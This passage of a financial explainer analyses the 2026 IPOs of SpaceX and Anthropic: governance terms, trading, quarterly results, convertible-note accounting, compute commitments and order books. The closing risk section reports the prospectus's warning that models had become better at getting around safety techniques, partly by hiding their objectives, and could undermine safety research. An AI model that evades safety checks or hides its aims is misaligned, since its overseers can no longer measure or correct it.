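SpaceX's bylaws require nearly all other disputes to go to the Texas Business Court or, failing that, to arbitration. Shareholders give up the right to a jury trial. They also give up class actions, which let many people with small losses sue together, and someone who has lost $2,000 will rarely pay a lawyer to sue alone.

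The Council of Institutional Investors asked SpaceX to drop these limits and give every share one vote. If the company insisted on two classes, the Council wanted the extra votes to expire within seven years unless each class voted to keep them. It also wanted independent reviews of SpaceX's dealings with Musk's other companies, including Tesla. Such dealings could involve large sums, as the merger with xAI had shown. SpaceX's charter lets Musk and some directors compete with the company and take certain business opportunities for themselves.

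Another objection was that SpaceX allowed some insiders to sell within two to three months, so later buyers would lose a legal protection sooner than under an ordinary 180-day lock-up. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over a false statement in a company's registration statement, but only if they can trace their shares to that registration. Tracing is easy while the only shares on the market are those from the IPO. Once insiders begin to sell older shares, the old and new shares mix in the clearing system and tracing becomes practically impossible.

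The main argument for founder control is that it protects projects that take a very long time. SpaceX spent years on reusable rockets and Starlink before they paid off, and shareholders who wanted profits sooner might have stopped either one. Colonising Mars would be even harder to justify to such shareholders. The Council itself acknowledged that founder-led companies "can and do create substantial value". Meta and Alphabet also have shares with extra votes, and investors could read SpaceX's terms before deciding whether to buy.

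This is a reasonable defence of the ten-vote shares, at least while Musk runs the company, but a much weaker one of the limits on lawsuits. Musk could outvote an impatient fund just as easily if shareholders could bring class actions, and banning those suits does not help SpaceX build rockets. The limits mainly protect the directors if they mislead investors or favour Musk's other companies. SpaceX went ahead with its two share classes three days after the letter, and investors bought every share on offer.

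### The first weeks of trading

SpaceX's shares opened at $150 on 12 June, reached $176.52 within an hour and closed at $160.95, according to the Space Foundation (2026). The close was 19% above the IPO price. If SpaceX had sold its IPO shares at the closing price, it would have received another $16.6 billion.

In mid-June the price briefly reached $225.64, as Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026) reports. That valued the company at nearly $3 trillion. Fortune (2026) gives a peak of $211, probably the highest closing price. SpaceX's business had not changed enough in a few days to add a trillion dollars to its value, but only about 5% of the shares were available to trade, so a fairly small number of eager buyers could move the price a long way.

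The shares then fell almost as fast as they had risen. On 31 July they closed at $108.37 (Holloway, 2026, *SpaceX Stock Price Crash Leaves Early Investors Down 32% in a Month*), 20% below the IPO price, and that may not have been their lowest point. Fortune (2026) reported that investors worried that Musk had oversold the prospects for space travel and Grok, that AI spending was too high, and that insiders would soon be free to sell. The last worry was about timing, because the lock-up releases had been public since the S-1.

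### The results and the autumn

SpaceX has published two sets of quarterly results since it listed. In the table below, the third-quarter figure for rocket revenue is total revenue minus revenue from the other two segments.

| 2026, in $ billions, rounded | January to March | April to June | July to September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space revenue (rockets) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Connectivity revenue (mainly Starlink) | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
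| AI revenue | 0.8 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Total revenue | 4.7 | 7.8 | 14.6 |
| Operating profit or loss | -1.9 | -0.1 | 2.8 |
| Net profit or loss | -4.3 | -0.5 | 4.4 |
| Capital spending | 10.1 | 18.4 | 19.6 |

SpaceX's shares rose 9.4% to $125.33 on 4 August, in the hours before the company released its first results since the IPO, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). SpaceX lost 9 cents a share, while analysts had forecast a loss of 26 cents, and its revenue was nearly $900 million above their estimate. The shares then fell by 11%.

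SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026) attributes the initial drop to capital spending, which is a believable explanation. Analysts had expected SpaceX to spend $48.7 billion over the whole year, Fortune reported, but at the second quarter's pace it would spend $73.5 billion. By the end of September it had spent $48.1 billion, nearly the full-year estimate.

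Musk answered the doubters with more ambitious forecasts. He predicted $1 trillion of revenue by 2030, more than fifty times the 2025 figure. He also said SpaceX would launch its first orbital data centres in 2027, a year earlier than the date in the S-1, and called them "not some far future, distant thing".

The August results also suggest how much SpaceX earns from its Anthropic contract. A buyer identified in SpaceX's filing only as "Customer B" supplied 19.5% of revenue, or about $1.5 billion for the quarter. The Next Web took this buyer to be Anthropic, and the amount is consistent with the $1.6 billion that SpaceX said its new computing contracts had added.

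SpaceX put the total contracted sales from these agreements at $14.1 billion. This is far below the $45 billion that Anthropic alone might pay over three years, because SpaceX counts only the period in which neither side can cancel. The lower figure is more useful for judging how secure the income is.

In the third quarter, AI revenue nearly tripled and overtook Starlink's. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributes the growth to computing leases, Grok, reported deals with Anthropic and Google, and the purchase of Cursor, an AI coding tool for which SpaceX had agreed to pay $60 billion. SpaceX depended heavily on Anthropic, a competitor that had become a customer for its chips. If Anthropic paid its full $1.25 billion a month, it supplied $3.75 billion in the quarter, about half of the AI revenue and a quarter of the company's total.

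In *SpaceX Q3 2026*, Boucher (2026) describes the quarter as SpaceX's first profitable one as a public company. Net profit was $4.4 billion, $1.6 billion more than operating profit. The difference came from items outside the running of the business, such as interest, investment gains or tax.

SpaceX was still investing $5 billion more than its revenue. Its cash fell from $93.5 billion at the end of June to $51.3 billion at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026). Capital spending accounted for less than half of that drop, and SpaceX may have moved some of the rest into securities, which the cash figure excludes.

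Investors liked these results better. The shares rose from $147.79 at the close on 20 October, just before the announcement, to $157.59 in trading that evening, according to *Earnings call transcript* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a repost of an Investing.com article. Capital spending was even higher than in the quarter whose results had upset investors in August, but now they could see revenue coming from it.

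Starship earned its first revenue in the third quarter. On 14 November, SpaceX caught the rocket's upper stage at the launch tower after 14 orbits, though the booster exploded.

The next large fall in SpaceX's share price came from its plan to put data centres in orbit. The company was raising money for AI with its chips as security, so lenders could take the chips if it failed to pay. Moadel (2026) reported in *SpaceX Falls 5%, Breaks Below IPO Price as Lenders Reportedly Balk* that bond buyers were demanding a steep premium and that the lenders wanted to stop Musk from launching those chips into space. Lenders could not repossess chips in orbit, which would explain their concern. The shares dropped about 5% on 20 November and went below $135 again.

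SpaceX's Class A shares were at $127.44 on 27 November, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). The percentage changes in EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026) imply a close of about $132 on 4 December. At that price, investors who bought in the IPO were down 2%, those who bought at the first trade were down 12%, and those who bought at the June high were down 41%. Investors who bought in the tender offer a year earlier, at the equivalent of $84.20, were still up 57%.

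## Anthropic: the claim to need less capital than its rivals, checked against its accounts

Anthropic's preparations became public on 2 December 2025, when the Financial Times reported that the company had hired Wilson Sonsini for an IPO that could come as early as 2026. Besides raising money, a listing would let Anthropic pay for large acquisitions with shares, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans an IPO as early as 2026, FT reports* (2025). Anthropic said it had no immediate plans to list. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic explores IPO plans as it contends OpenAI* reports that a spokesperson told Reuters the company had not decided when or even whether to do so.

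Anthropic already employed people with experience of stock market listings, including Krishna Rao, its chief financial officer since 2024, who had worked on Airbnb's IPO. Euronews described the new legal work as preparing the corporate structure for a possible listing. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers appear on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so the firm was still working for the company when it filed.

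### The pitch in January

On 3 January 2026 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, told CNBC that the company aimed to "do more with less". PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Criticizes Overspending by Rivals* took this as a criticism of other AI companies. According to Chang and Hsiao's *Anthropic champions efficiency over scale in AI infrastructure race*, she accepted that more computing power produces better models. But she argued that better algorithms and training data also improve them, and that companies with sustainable economics would lead in the long run.

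Anthropic's pitch made three claims that need separate tests. The first was that it spends less than its rivals to reach a given level of capability. The second was that its income comes from paying businesses, whereas a rival like OpenAI has to serve hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT for free. The third was that it would reach positive cash flow sooner. Anthropic projected this for 2027 or 2028, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, while OpenAI expected to burn cash until about 2030.

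Particle.news' *Anthropic Reasserts Efficiency-and-Safety Playbook in AI Race as It Scales Compute* reports that CNBC put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $100 billion in January. OpenAI had announced about $1.4 trillion. Outsiders could not check whether Anthropic was getting more out of each dollar, because neither company published what it cost to train a model. But it was reasonable to believe so, since Anthropic's models were competitive with OpenAI's.

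Anthropic's chief executive, Daniela's brother Dario Amodei, was also less sure that the company was buying less than its rivals. In a February interview, he accused unnamed rivals of "YOLOing" and acknowledged that Anthropic spent less than some of them. But he also said that it was buying an amount of computing "comparable to what the biggest players in the game are buying" (Fortune, 2026).

He had explained this caution at a conference in December 2025, saying that Anthropic would lose customers to competitors if it ordered too little computing capacity and might be unable to pay if it ordered too much. He said the company therefore planned for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, meaning it expected to do better about nine times out of ten (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

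### From $350 billion to $965 billion

On 12 February, Anthropic completed the funding round behind January's $350 billion valuation. It raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion, so the $350 billion reported in newspapers was the value before the new money. When Garfinkle (2025) wrote about the company in December, it was valued at $183 billion.

In late May Anthropic raised another $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, which Futurum Group noted was higher than OpenAI's. On 1 June it filed a confidential draft of its S-1, which it said gave it "the option to go public". Investors still had very little information. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a note for the data company PitchBook, described the company's quality as confirmed but its price as still "pending".

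The public S-1 followed on 26 October, with accounts up to the end of June. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter figures.

### Revenue and costs

Before these filings, outsiders tracked Anthropic mostly by its run-rate revenue, which scales up revenue from a recent period (often a single month) to a full year. It was $4 billion in July 2025 and above $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. By late May it had reached $47 billion.

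A company growing this fast has a run rate far above the revenue it has booked. Anthropic's run rate of $9 billion around the end of 2025 meant it was taking in about $750 million a month, but it had booked only $2.5 billion in the first nine months of that year. Even if every month of the last quarter had been as good as the final one, its 2025 revenue would have been less than $5 billion. The run rate was still a good guide to later revenue. A run rate of $47 billion is $3.9 billion a month, and Anthropic's booked revenue averaged just under that in the second quarter of 2026.

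*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the exact revenue and operating results from the amended filing. The first-quarter 2026 figures in the table below are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures. The adjusted figures leave out employees' share-based pay and charitable charges.

| 2026, in $ billions, rounded | January to March | April to June | July to September |
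| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Revenue a year earlier | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Operating profit or loss | -1.7 | 1.0 | -0.6 |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | -0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

Anthropic did better in the second quarter than it had told investors to expect. It had forecast an operating profit of $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion, and it made a profit of $974 million. In *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold*, The Next Web welcomed the booked figures as a replacement for the run rates investors had been using to value AI companies.

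Growth then slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic's models had also lost ground to OpenAI's over the summer, and he expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. (Growth of 47% in three months would still more than quadruple a company's revenue in a year.)

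Computing is Anthropic's largest expense. It cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026) and nearly $9 billion in the first half of the year (Radar Digital, *Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic measures its efficiency by dividing revenue by this cost. For each dollar it spent on computing, it had less than 70 cents of revenue at the end of 2025, about $1.40 in the first quarter of 2026 and $2.08 in the second.

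This ratio differs from gross margin, which is the percentage of revenue left after the costs of serving customers. Gross margin leaves out the cost of training new models, while Anthropic's compute figure appears to include it. Futurum Group put the gross margin at roughly 50% before the S-1 and gave a projection of 77% for later years. In the second quarter, all of Anthropic's computing cost 48% of its revenue. Serving customers must have cost less than that, so the gross margin had probably improved.

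Futurum Group also warned about comparing revenue across companies. Much of Anthropic's business comes through cloud providers that resell its models. If a customer pays Amazon $100 to use Claude and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic would record $100 in revenue and a $20 cost under gross reporting, or $80 in revenue under net reporting. Anthropic reported gross revenue, which makes it look larger next to rivals that report net revenue but doesn't change its profit.

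Anthropic made another operating loss in the third quarter, of $567 million. It blamed mainly $5.0 billion of computing rented under short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year ones, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. The donation charge is a fair explanation, since without it the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The computing is a weaker explanation, because Anthropic needed most of that capacity to serve its customers and could have avoided only the extra price of short-term contracts. It paid that price because it had ordered too little in advance, which was the risk Dario Amodei had accepted by planning for low growth.

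### How an $80.7 billion loss came with positive cash flow

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. In the same six months, its operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). After $482 million of capital spending, it had about $3.45 billion left.

Most of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can turn into shares. Amazon had invested in Anthropic this way. Its notes convert into about 1.84 billion shares, whatever the shares are worth (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Adding it Up*).

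Until the notes convert, they are a debt on Anthropic's books whose size depends on the share price. If each share is worth $30, Anthropic owes Amazon shares worth about $55 billion, and at $50 the figure is $92 billion. Anthropic has to revalue the debt every quarter and report any increase as an expense, so a rise from $30 to $50 would make it record a loss of $37 billion. It would pay no cash, because it will settle the debt by issuing shares.

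Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion between February and May, and the notes rose in value with it. They accounted for $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion first-half loss, according to EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026). The operating loss was only $0.7 billion, which leaves about $7.7 billion for other non-operating items.

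Anthropic's operating loss of $0.7 billion includes about $2.3 billion of share-based pay and other non-cash charges. Without them, it made an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion. Depreciation, interest and differences in timing, such as customers paying in advance or Anthropic paying suppliers later, can explain the remaining gap of about $2.3 billion between that profit and its positive cash flow.

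Anthropic's third-quarter loss was smaller, at $23.3 billion, but it too came mostly from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. This accounted for $21.9 billion of the loss, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a nine-month net loss of $104 billion, of which $94 billion was revaluation.

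Readers can learn almost nothing from these losses about how well the business is doing. If Anthropic's valuation had collapsed in the spring, the notes would have lost value and the company would have reported a gain. The amounts are also rough, because the shares had no market price until November. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

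The notes do dilute other shareholders' stakes. Amazon's 1.84 billion shares are about a tenth of Anthropic's fully diluted total, and at the IPO price they were worth $152.8 billion, far more than Amazon paid for them. But the number of shares was fixed from the start, so a valuation based on the fully diluted count already includes them. Mowshowitz regards the notes as effectively converted.

### Adding up the compute commitments

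In the last ten days of October, published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments ranged from $417 billion to about $800 billion. The S-1 described the contracts but left the total blank, as Rijo notes, so readers added up different parts of the filing. Anthropic gave its own total in November.

| Total | Date in 2026 | What it counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $518 billion | 21 October | Commitments over the next ten years, reported before the S-1 was public | Radar Digital |
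| $417 billion | 26 October | Contracts that start in 2026 or 2027 and last from one to 20 years | Forlini |
| $542–567 billion | 26 October | The $417 billion plus capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 | Forlini |
| $630 billion | 27 October | Seven large contracts for computing services and equipment leases | Tully |
| About $800 billion | 28 October | A reader's estimate of all commitments in the S-1 | Mowshowitz |
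| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Anthropic's total of purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September | EconoTimes |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same total, updated | EconoTimes |

Forlini dates the $417 billion of contracts to 31 December 2025. That date is doubtful, because CNBC reported commitments of only about $100 billion days later. Anthropic probably signed most of these contracts during 2026.

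Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also arrived at about $800 billion. One way to reach that figure is to take Forlini's total and add two other items she describes: up to $120.5 billion for computing from SpaceX through 2029, and $125.2 billion of lease payments for Anthropic Direct, the company's programme for setting up its own data centres. The result is between $788 billion and $813 billion, though it may count some contracts twice.

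Anthropic's own total of $895.4 billion is the best one to use, but about $213.8 billion of it belongs to agreements that Anthropic could still end or that depend on conditions not yet met. This leaves about $680 billion in firm commitments. Tully started from a smaller total of $630 billion and found that 70% of it, or $441 billion, was non-cancellable. Some of the contracts require Anthropic to pay for capacity even if it does not use it.

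The total also excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements that do not fix a dollar amount. These bring its planned payments to more than $1 trillion.

The payments are spread over almost two decades. In the November update, $70.7 billion was due in the 12 months after September 2026, $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $67.8 billion, slightly less than the payments due in the first 12 months. The company can meet those payments because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the IPO, but it needs revenue to keep growing quickly to meet the later ones.

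### The pitch after the accounts

Anthropic had spent only a small share of its investors' money by the time it filed. It had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, according to *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue* (Blake, 2026). Blake puts its cash at $112.4 billion, Tully gives $122 billion including short-term investments, and Mowshowitz puts the amount on hand at $131 billion. The last two figures imply that Anthropic had used between $10 billion and $19 billion. OpenAI reportedly burned about $8 billion in 2025.

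Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing is strong evidence that it had been frugal, but only indirect evidence about the capability of its models, because the ratio also depends on prices and demand. A direct test would compare what each company spent to train models of similar ability, which Anthropic's accounts do not allow. OpenAI's S-1 is still confidential, so the same ratio cannot be calculated for OpenAI.

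Anthropic also kept its own spending low by letting other companies pay for the buildings and chips. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that one financing vehicle, which bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, carries about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. TeraWulf, a data centre company, has leased Anthropic a site in Kentucky on a 20-year term. Other companies still have to raise this capital, and Anthropic pays for it through its rent. FAZ's *Warum Anthropic 80 Milliarden Dollar Verlust flott wegrechnet* describes the technology giants as financing one another with dizzying sums.

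Anthropic Direct will move more of that spending onto the company's own books, so capital spending will rise above the $482 million recorded in half a year. Partners will find the land and power and run the sites, while Anthropic buys or leases the equipment, which makes up around 80% of a data centre's cost. Its suppliers have offered to help finance this, including up to $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. The company expects the arrangement to be cheaper in the long run and to make it less dependent on cloud providers that also compete with it.

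By November, Anthropic's claim to need less capital than its rivals was out of date. Its two private rounds, IPO and private placement brought in about $213 billion in 2026, while OpenAI raised about $133 billion in the rounds reported up to early November. Anthropic's compute commitments, a fourteenth of OpenAI's in January, had grown ninefold. OpenAI told investors in February that it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, and Anthropic had already committed to three-quarters of that amount over the same period.

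The accounts support the claim about business customers much better. Services billed by use, mainly for businesses and developers, brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of revenue. Subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion. The number of customers that had spent at least $100,000 over the previous year rose from 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 a year later. More than 1,900 of them had spent over $1 million, and about 250 over $10 million. Existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier (a net revenue retention of about 900%).

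These numbers show a broad group of customers, but not how much of the revenue comes from the few largest. They don't make the revenue secure either, because companies that pay by use can cut their spending on Claude as quickly as they raised it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts this freedom with Anthropic's fixed computing bills. A business with free users has the same problem, and less revenue to cover its bills.

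Anthropic reached positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, at least half a year before 2027, the earliest date in its projections. It is much less certain that cash flow will stay positive. Adjusted operating profit was $2.5 billion in the third quarter, but the margin had already slipped from 19% to 15%. Anthropic is about to start buying equipment on a large scale, so in 2027 it may well spend more cash than it takes in.

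## Anthropic: the November 2026 offering and first weeks of trading

Anthropic first offered the public 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. At the top of that range, it would have raised $64.35 billion at a fully diluted valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Over the summer, investors had expected a valuation of $2 trillion, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026).

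The market had worsened since then. By mid-November the Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 large Nasdaq-listed companies, had fallen 13% from its October peak. Some companies also deliberately start with a low price, hoping that strong demand will raise the final price and that the shares will then trade well, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026).

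### How orders became a price

A fund can set a price limit on its order, for example 2 million shares at up to $76, or accept whatever price the company chooses. The orders are not binding, but they let the banks estimate demand at each price.

Harbour Pumps, the invented company whose IPO sold 2.5 million shares at $10, might have had a book like this:

| Price | Shares ordered |
| --- | --- |
| $9 | 10 million |
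| $10 | 6 million |
| $11 | 3 million |
| $12 | 2 million |

The banks could have sold every share at $11. At $10, they have orders for 6 million shares and can fill only about 42% of them. Investors who want more then buy on the exchange, which helps push the price up on the first day. In most American IPOs the company and its banks choose both the price and the buyers, whereas an auction would have given the shares to the highest bidders.

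Orders for Anthropic's shares reached about six times the number on offer by 12 November and almost seven times by 15 November, a faster pace than SpaceX's, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX’s pace* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO Draws $10 Billion-Plus Orders, Pricing at Top of Range* (2026) reports that several investors each ordered $10 billion or more and that the banks stopped taking orders at 4 p.m. on 17 November. Orders totalled nearly $500 billion, about $400 billion from institutions and the rest from individuals.

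That total exaggerates demand. *Anthropic's IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders* (Ehsan, 2026) points out that fund managers pad their orders because they expect the banks to cut them. Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares in the basic offering, about 16% of the orders. At that rate, a fund that wanted $1.6 billion of shares had to order $10 billion. Padding also encourages more padding, because a fund that hears orders are six times supply has a reason to make its own order six times larger.

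The final terms are better evidence of demand. On 18 November Anthropic set the price at $83, 6% above the $78 top of its range, and raised the number of shares to 980 million. This made the offering worth 26% more than the original one would have been at $78. Investors who had set a limit of $78 had to pay more or drop out. Ehsan notes that banks usually raise both the price and the size only when they expect demand to last beyond the first trade.

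On 10 November Anthropic had also reported run-rate revenue of $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month. Some investors were still unconvinced, including Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, who called the valuation "too rich for our tastes" (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*).

### Who got the shares

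Anthropic gave priority to its existing backers, and its bankers warned some other investors to expect fewer shares than they had hoped, according to The Straits Times. Some investors offered others part of their expected allocation for a fee, which also reduced their own risk.

The company set aside up to 20% of the shares for individuals who bought through brokers, compared with up to 30% at SpaceX. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, reports that individuals in Europe could take part too. The full 20% of the basic offering came to 196 million shares, worth $16.3 billion. Individuals placed about a fifth of the orders by value, so if they received the full 20%, they and the institutions got about the same fraction of what they ordered, on average.

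Anthropic's seven co-founders were the only existing shareholders who sold shares in the IPO. Each sold 3.38 million shares, worth almost exactly $250 million at $74, the middle of the price range, so they apparently chose the dollar amount first and worked out the number of shares from it. At the IPO price of $83, each received about $280 million.

The $26 billion private placement was the closest equivalent to the anchor investors in some IPOs, who commit to large purchases early and so reassure other buyers. Anthropic announced that the buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC. Nvidia had agreed to take about $10 billion. The buyers received Class N shares, which generally carry no votes.

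Investment by these companies is a weaker endorsement of the price than investment by ordinary funds would be. They make chips and memory or sell cloud services, so they profit when Anthropic spends more on computing. Nvidia could lose money on its Anthropic shares and still profit overall if the investment helped it sell enough chips.

### The first day

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the IPO price. They reached $115.10, according to Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News*, before closing at $97.17. The Nasdaq Composite index was up more than 1% after Anthropic's opening trade, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). But major American indexes later fell to seven-month lows on worries about AI, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

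An investor who got 100 shares in the IPO paid $8,300 and held shares worth $9,717 at the close, a gain of $1,417, or 17%. Someone who bought 100 shares at the open paid $11,150 and was down $1,433, or 13%, by the close.

Buyers in the IPO gained $14.17 a share, or about $16 billion on all 1.127 billion shares, including those from the over-allotment option. In that sense, the company, which sold most of the shares, gave up $15.6 billion, and the co-founders gave up about $48 million each. By the same measure, SpaceX gave up $16.6 billion.

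Anthropic probably could not have collected the whole $16 billion, because a closing price reflects only what buyers would pay for the shares that traded that day. To sell more than a billion shares at once, it might have had to accept less than $97.17. The price also fell to $73.85 within about a week, at which point the IPO buyers had a combined loss of $10.3 billion.

A company may still offer its shares at a price below where it expects them to trade. This can cost existing shareholders little when the company sells only a small stake. At $97.17 a share, Anthropic could have raised the same $91.6 billion by issuing about 161 million fewer shares, less than 1% of its fully diluted total. A failed offering could cost far more, because Anthropic will need to raise money again and pays its staff partly in shares.

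Investors with little information also need a discount. Suppose one of them orders $10,000 of shares in each of two IPOs. The first rises 20%, but well-informed funds want it too, so he receives only $1,000 of shares and gains $200. The funds avoid the second, so he gets his full order and loses $2,000 when the shares fall 20%. The two IPOs have an average return of zero, yet he has lost $1,800. Such investors will stop buying unless IPO shares are underpriced on average.

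A discount can also reward large funds for telling the banks honestly what they would pay. But banks can use cheap shares to win business from those same funds, so a company has reason to be suspicious when its bank recommends a low price. Anthropic at least priced its shares above the range it had marketed.

### From $73.85 to $121.04

| 2026 | Price | Buyer at $83 | Buyer at $111.50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
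| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% | -13% |
| Week of 23 November, low | $73.85 | -11% | -34% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% | -5% |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | +46% | +9% |

The low and the 30 November close are from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and the last close is from AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026).

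Anthropic's underwriters had little reason to support the price when it dropped below $83, because they had used their over-allotment option after one day of trading. They no longer needed to buy shares in the market unless they had sold more than the option covered.

The shares then rose 64% from their low to close at $121.04 on 3 December, which valued 18 billion shares at about $2.2 trillion. They had reached $123.18 earlier that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). AiSeek notes that the rebound coincided with debate about Anthropic's growth, its spending and proposals to slow some AI development, but none of these obviously explains such a rise. Senator Elizabeth Warren had written to Dario Amodei in October that the IPO could bring volatility and risk into the financial system, and Anthropic's own shares did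 prove volatile.

Late on 3 December, Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100 before trading began on 21 December. A rule that Nasdaq introduced in May allows large newly listed companies to join after as few as 15 trading days, a much shorter wait than before. SpaceX had joined under the same rule, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). The S&P 500 has different requirements, and Anthropic is unlikely to join it before late 2027, according to ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026).

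Funds with more than $800 billion in assets track the Nasdaq-100, and they must buy Anthropic's shares whatever the price. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) cites an estimate that they will buy about $6 billion worth, including $4.5 billion by the Invesco QQQ fund. At $121.04 a share, that is about 50 million shares, or 4% of those sold in the IPO. The purchases may have little effect on the price when they happen, because traders knew the rule and could buy in advance.

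### The risks in the prospectus

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 describe risks (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and the SEC's staff discourage them from adding reassurances. Anthropic's responses to these risks therefore appear mostly in its other statements and its actions.

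Anthropic had committed about $900 billion to the few suppliers it depends on for computing. Before the IPO, Dario Amodei called computing "the deepest business dilemma". Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX supply Anthropic and also offer their own AI models. Anthropic has responded by spreading its contracts among them and starting to buy equipment for its own sites. This gives it more choice of cloud provider but does less to protect it against a chip shortage, because TSMC manufactures most advanced AI chips, whichever company designs them.

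Anthropic can respond to worries about its reliance on large customers by pointing out that it has thousands of them, but it could still depend heavily on the largest few.

Anthropic's dispute with the American government could drive some customers away. The company had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic kept its restrictions and went to court. A federal district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

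Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Revenue still grew 47% in the third quarter, though agencies and military contractors may matter more in the long run than they did in those three months.

Hobbs doubted the valuation partly because he questioned whether Anthropic had lasting advantages over its rivals. Anthropic's main answer is to use its models to build better ones. Mowshowitz calls this the core of its business plan and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if this approach fails.

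This plan makes the safety risks harder to manage. Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that a misaligned model, one pursuing aims its developers did not intend, could undermine that work or weaken the training of later models. It also acknowledged that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives, so its measurements of their alignment might become less reliable.

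ABC News reported that security incidents Anthropic had disclosed and a researcher's prominent resignation had added to public concern in the months before the IPO. On the day Anthropic set its IPO price, a group of scientists signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company".

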